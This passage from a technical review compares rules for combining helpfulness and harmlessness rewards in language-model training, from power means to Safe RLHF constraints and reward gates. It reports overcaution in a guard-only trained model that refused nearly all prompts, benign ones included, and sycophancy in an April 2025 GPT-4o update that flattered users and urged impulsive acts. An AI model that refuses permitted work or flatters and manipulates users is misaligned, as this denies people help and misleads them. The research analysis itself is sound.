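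Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness usually produce decimals, so exact ties are rare. Among the refusals to give the senator's address, APO's scores 1.48 on helpfulness and Random's scores 1.23, so leximin ranks APO's higher without comparing their harmlessness. A developer could treat differences below 0.5 as ties, which would put Random's refusal first because its harmlessness score is higher (12.19 against 9.50).

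But a tolerance, which counts nearly equal scores as tied, can produce cycles. Take three answers with scores of (0, 10), (0.4, 5) and (0.8, 1). The first beats the second and the second beats the third, because in each pair the lowest scores are close enough to tie and the next-lowest scores decide. But the third beats the first, because their lowest scores, 0.8 and 0, are too far apart to tie. Rounding every score to fixed steps prevents cycles, although two nearly equal scores can still round to different steps.

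Leximin is also awkward as a training target because no single numerical reward can reproduce its ranking. For every real number $t$, the scores $(t, t+2)$ rank above $(t, t+1)$, and both rank below any pair with a higher minimum. A single reward would therefore need a separate, non-overlapping interval for every $t$, but only countably many such intervals fit on the number line. A developer can still use leximin to choose the winner of each pair for DPO or to compare finished models. Leximin would change nothing in max-min training with a KL penalty, because the penalty already leaves only one best policy, with no ties to break.

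## Which rules lie between the average and the worst?

With the average, one extra point on the stronger objective always makes up for one point lost on the weaker, while with the worst-objective score no number of extra points is enough. Developers can also choose a rule between these extremes, so that losing a point on the weaker objective lowers the combined score more when the weaker score is already low. They can compare such rules by their *exchange rate*, the number of points on the stronger objective that make up for losing one point on the weaker. The rates below hold only for small changes, because the rate shifts as the scores move.

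### Power means

For two positive scores, the *power mean* with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{H^p + S^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean of the helpfulness score $H$ and the harmlessness score $S$, $\left(\frac{H^p + S^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$, is the average when $p = 1$. It approaches the geometric mean, $\sqrt{HS}$, as $p$ approaches 0, and the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The exchange rate is how much the stronger score must rise to offset a small drop in the weaker one, per point lost. It equals the ratio of the stronger score to the weaker, raised to the power $1-p$, so it is 1 for every finite $p$ when the scores are equal.

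Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on one objective and 0.1 on the other, and a second answer scores 0.45 on both. The second answer's power mean is 0.45 for every $p$. The table shows the first answer's power mean, which depends on $p$.

| Exponent $p$ | Power mean of 0.9 and 0.1 | Exchange rate at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.30 | 9 |
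| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.18 | 81 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.10 | No amount is enough |

The first answer has the higher average and the second has the higher minimum. Their ranking reverses where $2^p + (2/9)^p = 2$, near $p = 0.74$, so a fairly small move away from the average puts the second, more balanced answer first.

Power means need positive scores, and raw reward-model scores are often negative. The phishing refusal with a warning scored −5.06 for helpfulness, which has no real square root. A developer could add a constant to make every score positive, but the constant then affects the ranking. With the geometric mean, adding more than 1.125 to all four scores in the example puts the unbalanced answer first again. (The average and the minimum don't have this problem, as long as both objectives get the same constant.)

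### Training on a power mean

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, train language models on power means. A developer could simply compute the power mean of each answer's scores and use it as the reward, but would have to retrain the model after every change to $p$ or to the weights. Their method, MOPO, works through a series of ordinary weighted sums instead:

1. Choose $p$ and a required level $c$. All combinations of mean scores whose power mean is at least $c$ form the *target set*.
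2. Measure the current policy's mean scores, minus the KL penalty, and find the nearest point in the target set.
3. Turn the direction from the current scores to that point into weights, and find the best policy for that weighted sum.
4. Repeat from step 2.

For example, suppose the rule is the minimum and the required level is 0.5. If the policy scores 0.7 and 0.2, the nearest point in the set is 0.7 and 0.5, so all the weight goes on the second objective. If it scores 0.4 and 0.2, the shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

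In their experiments, Xiong and Singh trained one specialist model per objective. They combined the specialists as MPO does, so a new $p$ requires a new search but no new training. The method averages each objective's scores over all prompts before applying the power mean, so a policy can reach the target even if it gives some users harmful answers and others useless ones.

They prove that with $m$ objectives and a target value $c$, the resulting policy's worst-objective value falls short of the best achievable value $c^*$ by at most $(\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c^*-c|$. With two objectives, an error of 0.1 in the target therefore lowers the worst-objective value by at most about 0.24. They also prove that the policy's distance from the target set approaches the smallest possible distance as the data and the number of rounds grow. The part of the bound that depends on rounds shrinks inversely with the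 square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes rewards that are linear in known features and covers a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The experiments used neural networks and seven rounds, and averaged the directions, so they test a related algorithm rather than the one in the theorem.

One experiment with $p = 0.5$ compared MOPO with three baselines on Llama 2 7B, using five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness and five of harmlessness and humor. MOPO ended closest to the target set in nine of the ten settings. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, its distance was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for a fixed-weight mixture of specialists. But on harmlessness and humor, MOPO and this mixture were within 0.01 of each other in three of five settings. The measure also favors MOPO, because the fixed-weight baselines don't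 aim at the target set.

The third baseline trains directly on the power mean and replaces negative rewards with zero. It came last in nine of the ten settings. Xiong and Singh suspect that training stalls because setting negative rewards to zero removes the signal the policy needs to improve. If so, clipping is a poor way to meet the requirement for positive scores, since the signal is lost where the model performs worst.

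For the minimum, Xiong and Singh compared MOPO with max-min training. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOPO scored 0.034 and 0.497, better on both than max-min training's −0.135 and 0.393. On harmlessness and humor, MOPO scored 1.097 and 1.297, while max-min training scored 1.530 and 1.146 and so had the higher minimum. They describe MOPO's performance as better overall, but by their own criterion each method did better once. In the second comparison, MOPO's scores were also further from its target of 1.5 for each objective, at a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.35 for max-min training.

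### Soft minimums and Tchebycheff rules

A *soft minimum* also moves between the average and the minimum, but it accepts negative scores:

$$M_t = -t \log\left(\frac{e^{-H/t} + e^{-S/t}}{2}\right).$$

The soft minimum with temperature $t$ is nearly the minimum when $t$ is close to zero and nearly the average when $t$ is very large. A small gain in the lower score counts $e^{G/t}$ times as much as the same gain in the higher score, where $G$ is the gap between them. This exchange rate is 1 when the scores are equal. With $t = 1$, it is about 20 when they are 3 points apart and about 22,000 when they are 10 apart. An answer that scores 0.45 on both objectives ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.1 when $t$ is below about 1.58.

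Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change how a soft minimum ranks answers, but adding a constant to only one score can, so the soft minimum still requires reward models with a common zero.

*Tchebycheff* rules measure each score from an *ideal point*, the best value that the objective could reach. The hard version minimises the largest weighted shortfall from that point. This can help when scores on one objective are naturally low, like complexity on HelpSteer. If the ideal is 55 for complexity and 90 for correctness, an answer that scores 50 and 75 falls short by 5 and 15. With equal weights, correctness is then the objective to improve, although complexity has the lower score.

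The smooth version replaces the largest shortfall with a soft maximum. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it as a score to maximise:

$$-\mu \log \sum_{k} \exp\left(\frac{w_k (z_k - r_k)}{\mu}\right),$$

where $z_k$ is the ideal value for objective $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. With two equal weights and the same ideal value for both objectives, this ranks answers exactly as a soft minimum with $t = 2\mu$ does. At scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the exchange rate is 1.5 for $\mu = 1$ and 55 for $\mu = 0.1$. The method rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training, and places the ideal just out of reach above 1. One freak result can therefore stretch the range and shrink every other difference on that objective.

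*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that users can steer between objectives, found that smooth Tchebycheff was the most robust of several rules on problems with highly non-convex Pareto fronts. The three-answer example has such a front. Partial help (2 and 2) lies below the straight line between refusing (0 and 4) and complying (6 and 0), so no weighted sum selects it. A soft minimum of each answer's own scores selects it, and so does any power mean with $p$ below 0.63.

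This advantage disappears if a developer applies the rule to mean scores, because a policy can reach any point on that line by sometimes refusing and sometimes complying. *GraphAllocBench* doesn't test language models, so its finding is mainly a reason to try smooth Tchebycheff on single answers.

The language-model evidence is mixed. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics tests, smooth Tchebycheff made the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base clearer and more concise but less accurate. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it improved all three qualities, while equal weights lowered accuracy. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, smooth Tchebycheff lowered accuracy on all except Qwen3-8B-Base.

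### The log-sigmoid sum

Power means need positive scores, and a win probability against a reference answer is always positive. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues built a rule on this in 2024. They call an answer good on an objective if an annotator would prefer it to the reference answer, and they maximise

$$u = \log \sigma(H - H_{\text{ref}}) + \log \sigma(S - S_{\text{ref}}).$$

The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, under which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{u/\beta}$. If $u$ is the log of the probability that the answer is good, and $\beta$ is 1, the multiplier is that probability. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is the reference model's distribution over answers, given that the answer is good.

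For two objectives, the goal is an answer that is good on both. If the two judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the probability that an answer is good on both is the product of the two probabilities, and the log of that product is the sum above. The rule therefore ranks answers by the geometric mean of their two win probabilities.

One example compares two answers with equal raw sums. The first has win probabilities of 90% and 90%, and the second has 45% and 99%. Training on the plain sum raises both answers equally. The probabilities of being good on both objectives are $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the first and $0.45 \times 0.99 = 0.446$ for the second, so training on the log-sigmoid sum raises the first answer 1.8 times as much as the second.

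The choice of rule depends on whether the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. If the annotators who find an answer harmless are also the ones most likely to find it helpful, the chance that it is good on both can be as high as the lower of the two probabilities. If the two judgments oppose each other as strongly as possible, the chance falls to the sum of the probabilities minus one (or zero, if that is negative). A developer who accepts "good on both" as the goal would therefore use the minimum in the first case, the average in the second, and the product in the intermediate case where the judgments are independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell which case applies from the individual rewards.

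The log-sigmoid also flattens gains above the reference point. One more point of reward adds 0.95 to $u$ three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and only 0.05 three points above it. For instance, raising an answer's win probability from 99% to 99.9% makes it ten times as likely relative to others under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the log-sigmoid. Reward models are unlikely to measure such a difference reliably, so the flattening limits how far the policy can exploit reward-model errors.

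When both scores are equally far above their references, or equally far below, the exchange rate is 1. If helpfulness is 3 points above its reference and harmlessness is 3 below, the rate is 20. But when both are well below, the rule is almost a plain sum. With helpfulness 3 points below and harmlessness 10 below, the rate is only 1.05. The rule's protection of the weaker objective therefore depends on the stronger one already being good enough.

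To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on prompts from the helpfulness part of HH. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, using the best of nine weightings. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The log-sigmoid sum won more often at every KL divergence, and its lead was largest at high divergence, where the baseline's win rate declined. They plot this advantage as curves and don't summarize it in one number.

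The log-sigmoid sum also did better when they chose the best of up to 191 sampled answers, without any training. These answers stay close to the starting model, where reward models are more reliable, so the gain probably comes from favoring answers that do well on both objectives, and not just from less exploitation of the reward models. However, the measure of success also requires doing well on both objectives, so it suits this rule better than a plain sum. The larger reward model also learned from the same comparisons as the reward models used in training, and may share some of their errors.

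### Concave utilities

Economists have long used *concave* utility functions, in which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply such a function to rewards. Their starting point is the Inada conditions, under which a good is enormously valuable to someone who has almost none of it and almost worthless to someone who has plenty. In the version they chose, the transformed harmlessness score is

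$$f(S) = \begin{cases} \log(S - \tau + 1) & \text{if } S > \tau \\ b\,(S - \tau) & \text{if } S \le \tau, \end{cases}$$

with a threshold $\tau$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 2. They add this to the untransformed helpfulness score. When harmlessness is negative, a lost point of harmlessness costs as much as 2 points of helpfulness, whether the score is −1 or −30. This part of the function doesn't satisfy the Inada conditions, since the value of a point stays constant instead of soaring as the score falls. When both scores are 3, a lost point of harmlessness costs only about a quarter of a point of helpfulness.

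In the Silk Road example, the correct description scored 5.56 points higher for helpfulness than the one with invented founders, but 2.21 points lower for harmlessness. A moderate rate of 2 ranks the correct description first, but any rate above 2.52 would rank the invented one first, as the worst-objective score did.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on HH with this transformed reward and with the plain sum, then used a larger Gemma model to compare the answers. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transformed reward won about 34% of the comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those that weren't ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

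They also changed one part of the function at a time. The win rates below leave out ties.

| Reward for harmlessness | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double slope below zero, log above | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| Double slope below zero, straight line above | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Single slope below zero, log above | 88% | 7% | 82% |

Without the log, the rule still beat the plain sum on both objectives, so diminishing returns weren't needed for the improvement. With the log but a single slope, the model gave evasive answers and lost nearly all the helpfulness comparisons that weren't ties. That is surprising, because flattening the harmlessness reward should make helpfulness matter more. This third version closely resembles a log-sigmoid with its reference fixed at zero, which Wang and colleagues had found worse than the raw reward on helpfulness.

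The plain sum was also a weak baseline. When asked about food and culture, the model trained on it produced stock pleasantries, a smiley face and a string of medical disclaimers. A fairer test would include a sum that gives harmlessness double weight, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Soft maximin

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert for the AI safety community, describes a steeper function for agents in general. It gives diminishing returns for gains and exponentially growing penalties for losses. The function is meant to make an agent avoid moral losses before it seeks moral gains, while still letting it act when every option involves a trade-off. They later published the approach as *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023). Smith (2022), in *Improving performance in multi-objective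 decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, calls one version "split-function exp-log loss aversion".

A simple function of this kind is $\log(1+x)$ when $x$ is positive and $1 - e^{-x}$ when $x$ is negative. The table compares its exchange rates with those of the other rules that accept negative scores. Each rate is the number of helpfulness points needed to make up for losing one harmlessness point when every reference and threshold is zero.

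| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Soft minimum ($t = 1$) | Log-sigmoid sum | Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3, −3 | 403 | 20 | 2 | 80 |
| 3, −10 | 442,000 | 21 | 2 | 88,000 |
| −3, −10 | 1,097 | 1.05 | 2 | 1,097 |

On raw reward-model scores, the two steep rules soon behave like the minimum. Harmlessness scores of −30 occur, and at that level an exponential penalty would make a one-point error in the harmlessness score outweigh any plausible difference in helpfulness. Steep rules are more usable after a developer has compressed the scores into a narrow range.

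The evidence for soft maximin comes from toy problems. In one called BreakableBottles, an agent has to complete a task while limiting side effects. Smith and colleagues report that their agent solved it faster than one that had to reach a set level of safety before working on the task. They list the choice of scale and zero point for each objective as unsolved problems. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and steep penalties might never act.

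### Multiplying the two scores

The most prominent use of a rule between the average and the worst is at OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues confirm that safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, multiplies helpfulness by safety:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the safety policy gets $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline, minor violation gets a score in between. The product ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, so the exchange rate is the higher score divided by the lower. This rate is 1 when the scores are equal and 9 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. An answer with $s = 0$ gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

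The product penalizes unhelpful answers as heavily as unsafe ones. A bare refusal with $h = 0.2$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.20, while a borderline violation with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$ scores 0.27. Both answers have the same average, but the product ranks the less safe one higher. OpenAI's broader definition of helpfulness reduces this risk. If a well-explained refusal with good alternatives gets $h = 0.6$, it scores 0.60, well above the violation's 0.27.

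A product also differs from a sum of logs in training, even though the two rank answers identically. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, training on the product multiplies the odds of a perfect answer over one with a reward of zero by only 2.7. With a sum of logs, a score of zero would give a reward of minus infinity, and the policy would never produce the answer.

To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious prompts by more than 1 point over refusal training, on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so much of this gain may reflect more informative refusals. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse,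 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The remaining failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training. In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, safety was about equal and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

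Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion against refusal training, otherwise matched | 90% against 87% | 53% against 30% |
| GPT-5 against o3 | 90% against 85% | 56% against 32% |

The reviewers also favored the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This is good evidence for the training method as a whole, but the formula wasn't the only difference between the matched models. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, and its reward gave credit for indirect help. Yuan and colleagues don't report a model trained on the average or the minimum of the same two scores, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from multiplying them.

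## When is a minimum safety standard used instead?

Under most rules between the average and the worst, enough extra helpfulness can still make up for a loss of harmlessness. A developer who wants to rule out that trade below a certain level can set a floor for harmlessness, and then look for the most helpful policy that meets it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[H] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[S] \ge s_0.$$

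The worst-objective score treats helpfulness and harmlessness alike, since it equals whichever is lower. A minimum safety standard instead makes harmlessness a requirement and helpfulness the goal. Once a policy meets the minimum $s_0$, further harmlessness adds no reward, while more helpfulness is always better.

For the phishing request, the worst-objective score ranked the refusal with a warning below a hypothetical answer that gave away some usable advice. A floor of zero on each answer rules out that hypothetical answer. The safe alternative then ranks above the refusal, because both meet the floor and the alternative is more helpful.

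A minimum safety standard also requires less of the reward models, because the developer never compares a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score. It therefore doesn't matter that the zero of the helpfulness scale is arbitrary. Only the harmlessness scale needs a meaningful level at which to set the minimum.

The table applies several rules, again without a KL penalty, to the risky request. The model can refuse it (0 for helpfulness, 4 for harmlessness), fulfil it (6 and 0) or answer it in part (2 and 2).

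| Rule | Resulting behavior | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min on the mean scores | Comply 40%, refuse 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Floor of 2 on mean harmlessness | Comply 50%, refuse 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Floor of 2 on every answer's harmlessness | Always help in part | 2 | 2 |
| Harmlessness first, then helpfulness | Always refuse | 0 | 4 |

Requiring a mean harmlessness score of at least 2.4 would produce the same policy as max-min training here. The only difference is that the developer chooses the minimum, whereas max-min training settles wherever the helpfulness and harmlessness scores happen to meet. A minimum on the mean still lets the model comply in full with harmful requests half the time, because refusals offset the harmful answers in the average.

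### How Safe RLHF adjusts the weight

Dai and colleagues introduced this approach to language-model training in 2023 with Safe RLHF. They wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the mean cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$. Cost is the negative of harmlessness, so $d$ is the minimum allowed mean harmlessness. They set $d$ to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to 3 in the other two.

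To enforce the floor, they used a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price that rises when the policy exceeds its safety budget and can fall once the policy is safely within it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
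2. A moving average of the costs gives the violation, $J = \mathbb{E}[C] + d$, which is positive when the policy misses the floor.
3. The multiplier changes according to $\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda J$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed.
4. The policy trains on $(H - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$.

Because $C = -S$, the expression in step 4 is a weighted average of the two scores, with weight $1/(1+\lambda)$ on helpfulness and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ on harmlessness. The first round started at $\lambda = 1$, where the expression equals the average score, and used $\alpha = 0.01$. If the mean cost is then 5 points over the limit, $\ln\lambda$ rises by 0.05 and the weight on harmlessness rises from 50% to about 51%. The weight keeps rising as long as the cost stays over the limit.

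Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ above zero but makes a small $\lambda$ slow to increase. A violation that raises $\lambda$ by 5% at $\lambda = 1$ raises it by only 0.5% at $\lambda = 0.1$.

After three rounds, crowdworkers found 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. In human comparisons, its Elo rating (a score fitted to wins and losses) rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means it would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% and 80% of the time. The constraint wasn't the only reason for the improvement, because Dai and colleagues also collected new labels in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

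### The comparison with seven fixed weights

A separate experiment by Dai and colleagues is a better test of the moving multiplier. They trained on $H - \nu C$ with the weight $\nu$ fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. A weight of 1 amounts to training on the average score, so in this experiment a minimum safety standard worked better than the average.

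In theory, though, the right fixed weight can do just as well, as it can in max-min training. Huang and colleagues show in their work on one-shot alignment that this holds for a minimum safety standard if some policy can exceed it. The seven weights tested may have missed the right one, since none was between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Or changing the weight during training may lead a neural network to a better solution. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show a practical advantage, because Safe RLHF did better in one run than the search over fixed weights did in seven.

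The multiplier also depends on the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe. Without that boundary, there is no violation to measure and the method reduces to a fixed weight. But a boundary alone isn't enough. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

### What later constrained methods found

Later work mostly addresses two weaknesses: the multiplier can behave badly during training, and a policy that met the limit in training may not meet it afterwards. (RePO and RAD deal with a different problem, that of very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones.)

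The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it can overshoot and swing back. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, lists oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common faults of such methods. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update designed to settle on a final policy. It also combines preset weights for some objectives with multipliers for those that have a floor. The policy may still break the limit while the multiplier adapts, which matters if people are already using the model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to meet the limit, including those used only to gather data.

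The one-shot method of Huang and colleagues keeps the multiplier fixed during training and defines the floor as a margin over the reference model's harmlessness. The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels, as it does in centring, so a harmlessness model trained only on comparisons is enough. But if the reference model is very unsafe, the trained model may still be unsafe even after a large improvement.

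#### Testing the floor before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a stricter limit. It then measures the trained policy's costs on the $m$ held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound for the mean cost, $\bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs and $t$ depends on the confidence required. If the bound is above the original limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

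For example, suppose the limit is zero, the mean cost on 1,000 prompts is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 8. The 95% bound is $-0.3 + 1.65 \times 8/\sqrt{1000} = 0.12$, so the policy fails although its measured mean is within the limit. With 4,000 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the bound would be −0.09 and the policy would pass.

The guarantee covers the mean learned cost on prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's labels for safe and unsafe answers. Zero on their scale is therefore arbitrary, and a policy with a mean cost below zero isn't necessarily safe.

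#### When the scorer is biased

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how a misplaced zero affects the multiplier. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, with two limits: the model should assist with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of benign ones. Each limit had its own multiplier. A second, frozen model estimated the probability that each answer was harmful or a refusal.

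This scorer ranked answers well, but its mean refusal probability was 18% where the labeled rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, the policy would have needed a refusal rate of −6% to appear within the 10% limit. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, which discouraged refusals and worked against the limit on harm. A bias in the other direction can make a limit ineffective, because the multiplier falls to zero while the model still exceeds the limit.

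Han found another fault in the training algorithm, GRPO. On a harmful prompt, the reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm. GRPO standardises the rewards for each prompt's answers, so the factor $1+\lambda$ cancels and raising the multiplier $\lambda$ never strengthens the penalty. With this fault, the limits didn't reduce harm (10.2%, against 8.9% with no limits).

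To fix this, Han standardised each objective before weighting it, a technique from earlier work, and used labeled training answers to correct the scorer's probabilities. The table shows means over three training runs. Both versions with limits include the standardisation.

| Training | Harmful answers | Benign requests refused | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
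| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

Correcting the scores cut harmful answers by more than a third, and the refusal multiplier dropped to zero because the model was well within the refusal limit. The refusal rates come from only 100 requests, but over-refusal was 2% or less in a larger test of 400.

In another test, training with harm limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harmful-answer rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on new adversarial prompts. Tighter limits made the model safer, but the strictest limit still gave a rate above 5% on these prompts.

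### Putting harmlessness first

Some developers want harmlessness to have *lexicographic* priority, which means maximising harmlessness and using helpfulness only to break ties. Leximin instead starts with whichever score is lowest, rather than with a fixed objective.

Helpfulness hardly ever counts under this rule because exact ties in harmlessness are rare. On the phishing request, the refusal with a warning beats the much more helpful safe alternative because the refusal scores higher on harmlessness. *SPA* (2025) formulates safety-first alignment this way but describes finishing the optimisation of harmlessness before starting on helpfulness as infeasible, so it approximates the priority by building preference pairs for methods such as DPO.

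The rule is more practical with a yes-or-no safety label. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a simple baseline that picks the more helpful answer if both answers in a pair are harmless, and the harmless one if only one is. The safe alternative then beats the refusal with a warning. Lexicographic priority on a label works much like a floor on each answer, because a response gains nothing by being safer than the label requires.

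### Gates that switch between scores

A *gate* uses one score in some cases and another score in the rest. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example from the training of its chat models. With safety and helpfulness scores between 0 and 1, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } S < 0.15 \\ H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Meta labeled the prompts that might draw out unsafe answers and ignored helpfulness when scoring responses to them. A bare refusal with a safety score of 0.95 would therefore score higher than a useful answer with a safety score of 0.90.

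On other prompts, only answers below the cut-off of 0.15 got their safety score as the reward. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below this cut-off were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The gate could also give an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would get 0.14, while a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would get 0.05. Meta then transformed and standardised the rewards, but those steps don't change their order.

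The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a gate with fixed penalties. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text safe, unsafe or controversial and can also detect refusals. The team used it to train Qwen3-4B, a model that can reason before it answers. If $H$ is the score from a separate helpfulness model, the hybrid reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, H) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

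The formula takes a minimum, but −10 and −5 are constants rather than harmlessness scores, so this isn't a worst-objective score. The constants cap the reward for an unsafe answer or a refusal, however high its helpfulness score. The caps don't guarantee the intended order, because a safe answer with a helpfulness score of −12 would still rank below an unsafe one with −10.

The team compared this with a guard-only reward, which is 1 if the classifier labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The results below are for the model without its reasoning mode. Two other models judged safety, and Arena-Hard measured general answer quality.

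| Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The guard-only model became safe by refusing nearly everything. Most of the test prompts were harmful (2,000 of 2,210), so a high refusal rate is partly justified. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts. The hybrid model mostly responded safely without refusing, although the two judges' estimates of how often it did so differ by almost 12 points. The hybrid model's score on GPQA, a knowledge test, also fell from 55.9 to 51.2 in reasoning mode.

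### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

Developers can also apply minimum safety standards when they decide whether to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

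According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

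OpenAI then announced that problems with a model's behavior, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. This works like a set of minimum standards, since good results elsewhere no longer make up for a failure.

OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment of an update that changed several things at once. The update wasn't an experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI didn't compare an average score with a worst-objective score or a floor. It also had no release test for sycophancy, so neither a floor nor a worst-objective score based on its existing tests would have caught the problem.

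### Who sets the floor, and what if it is wrong?

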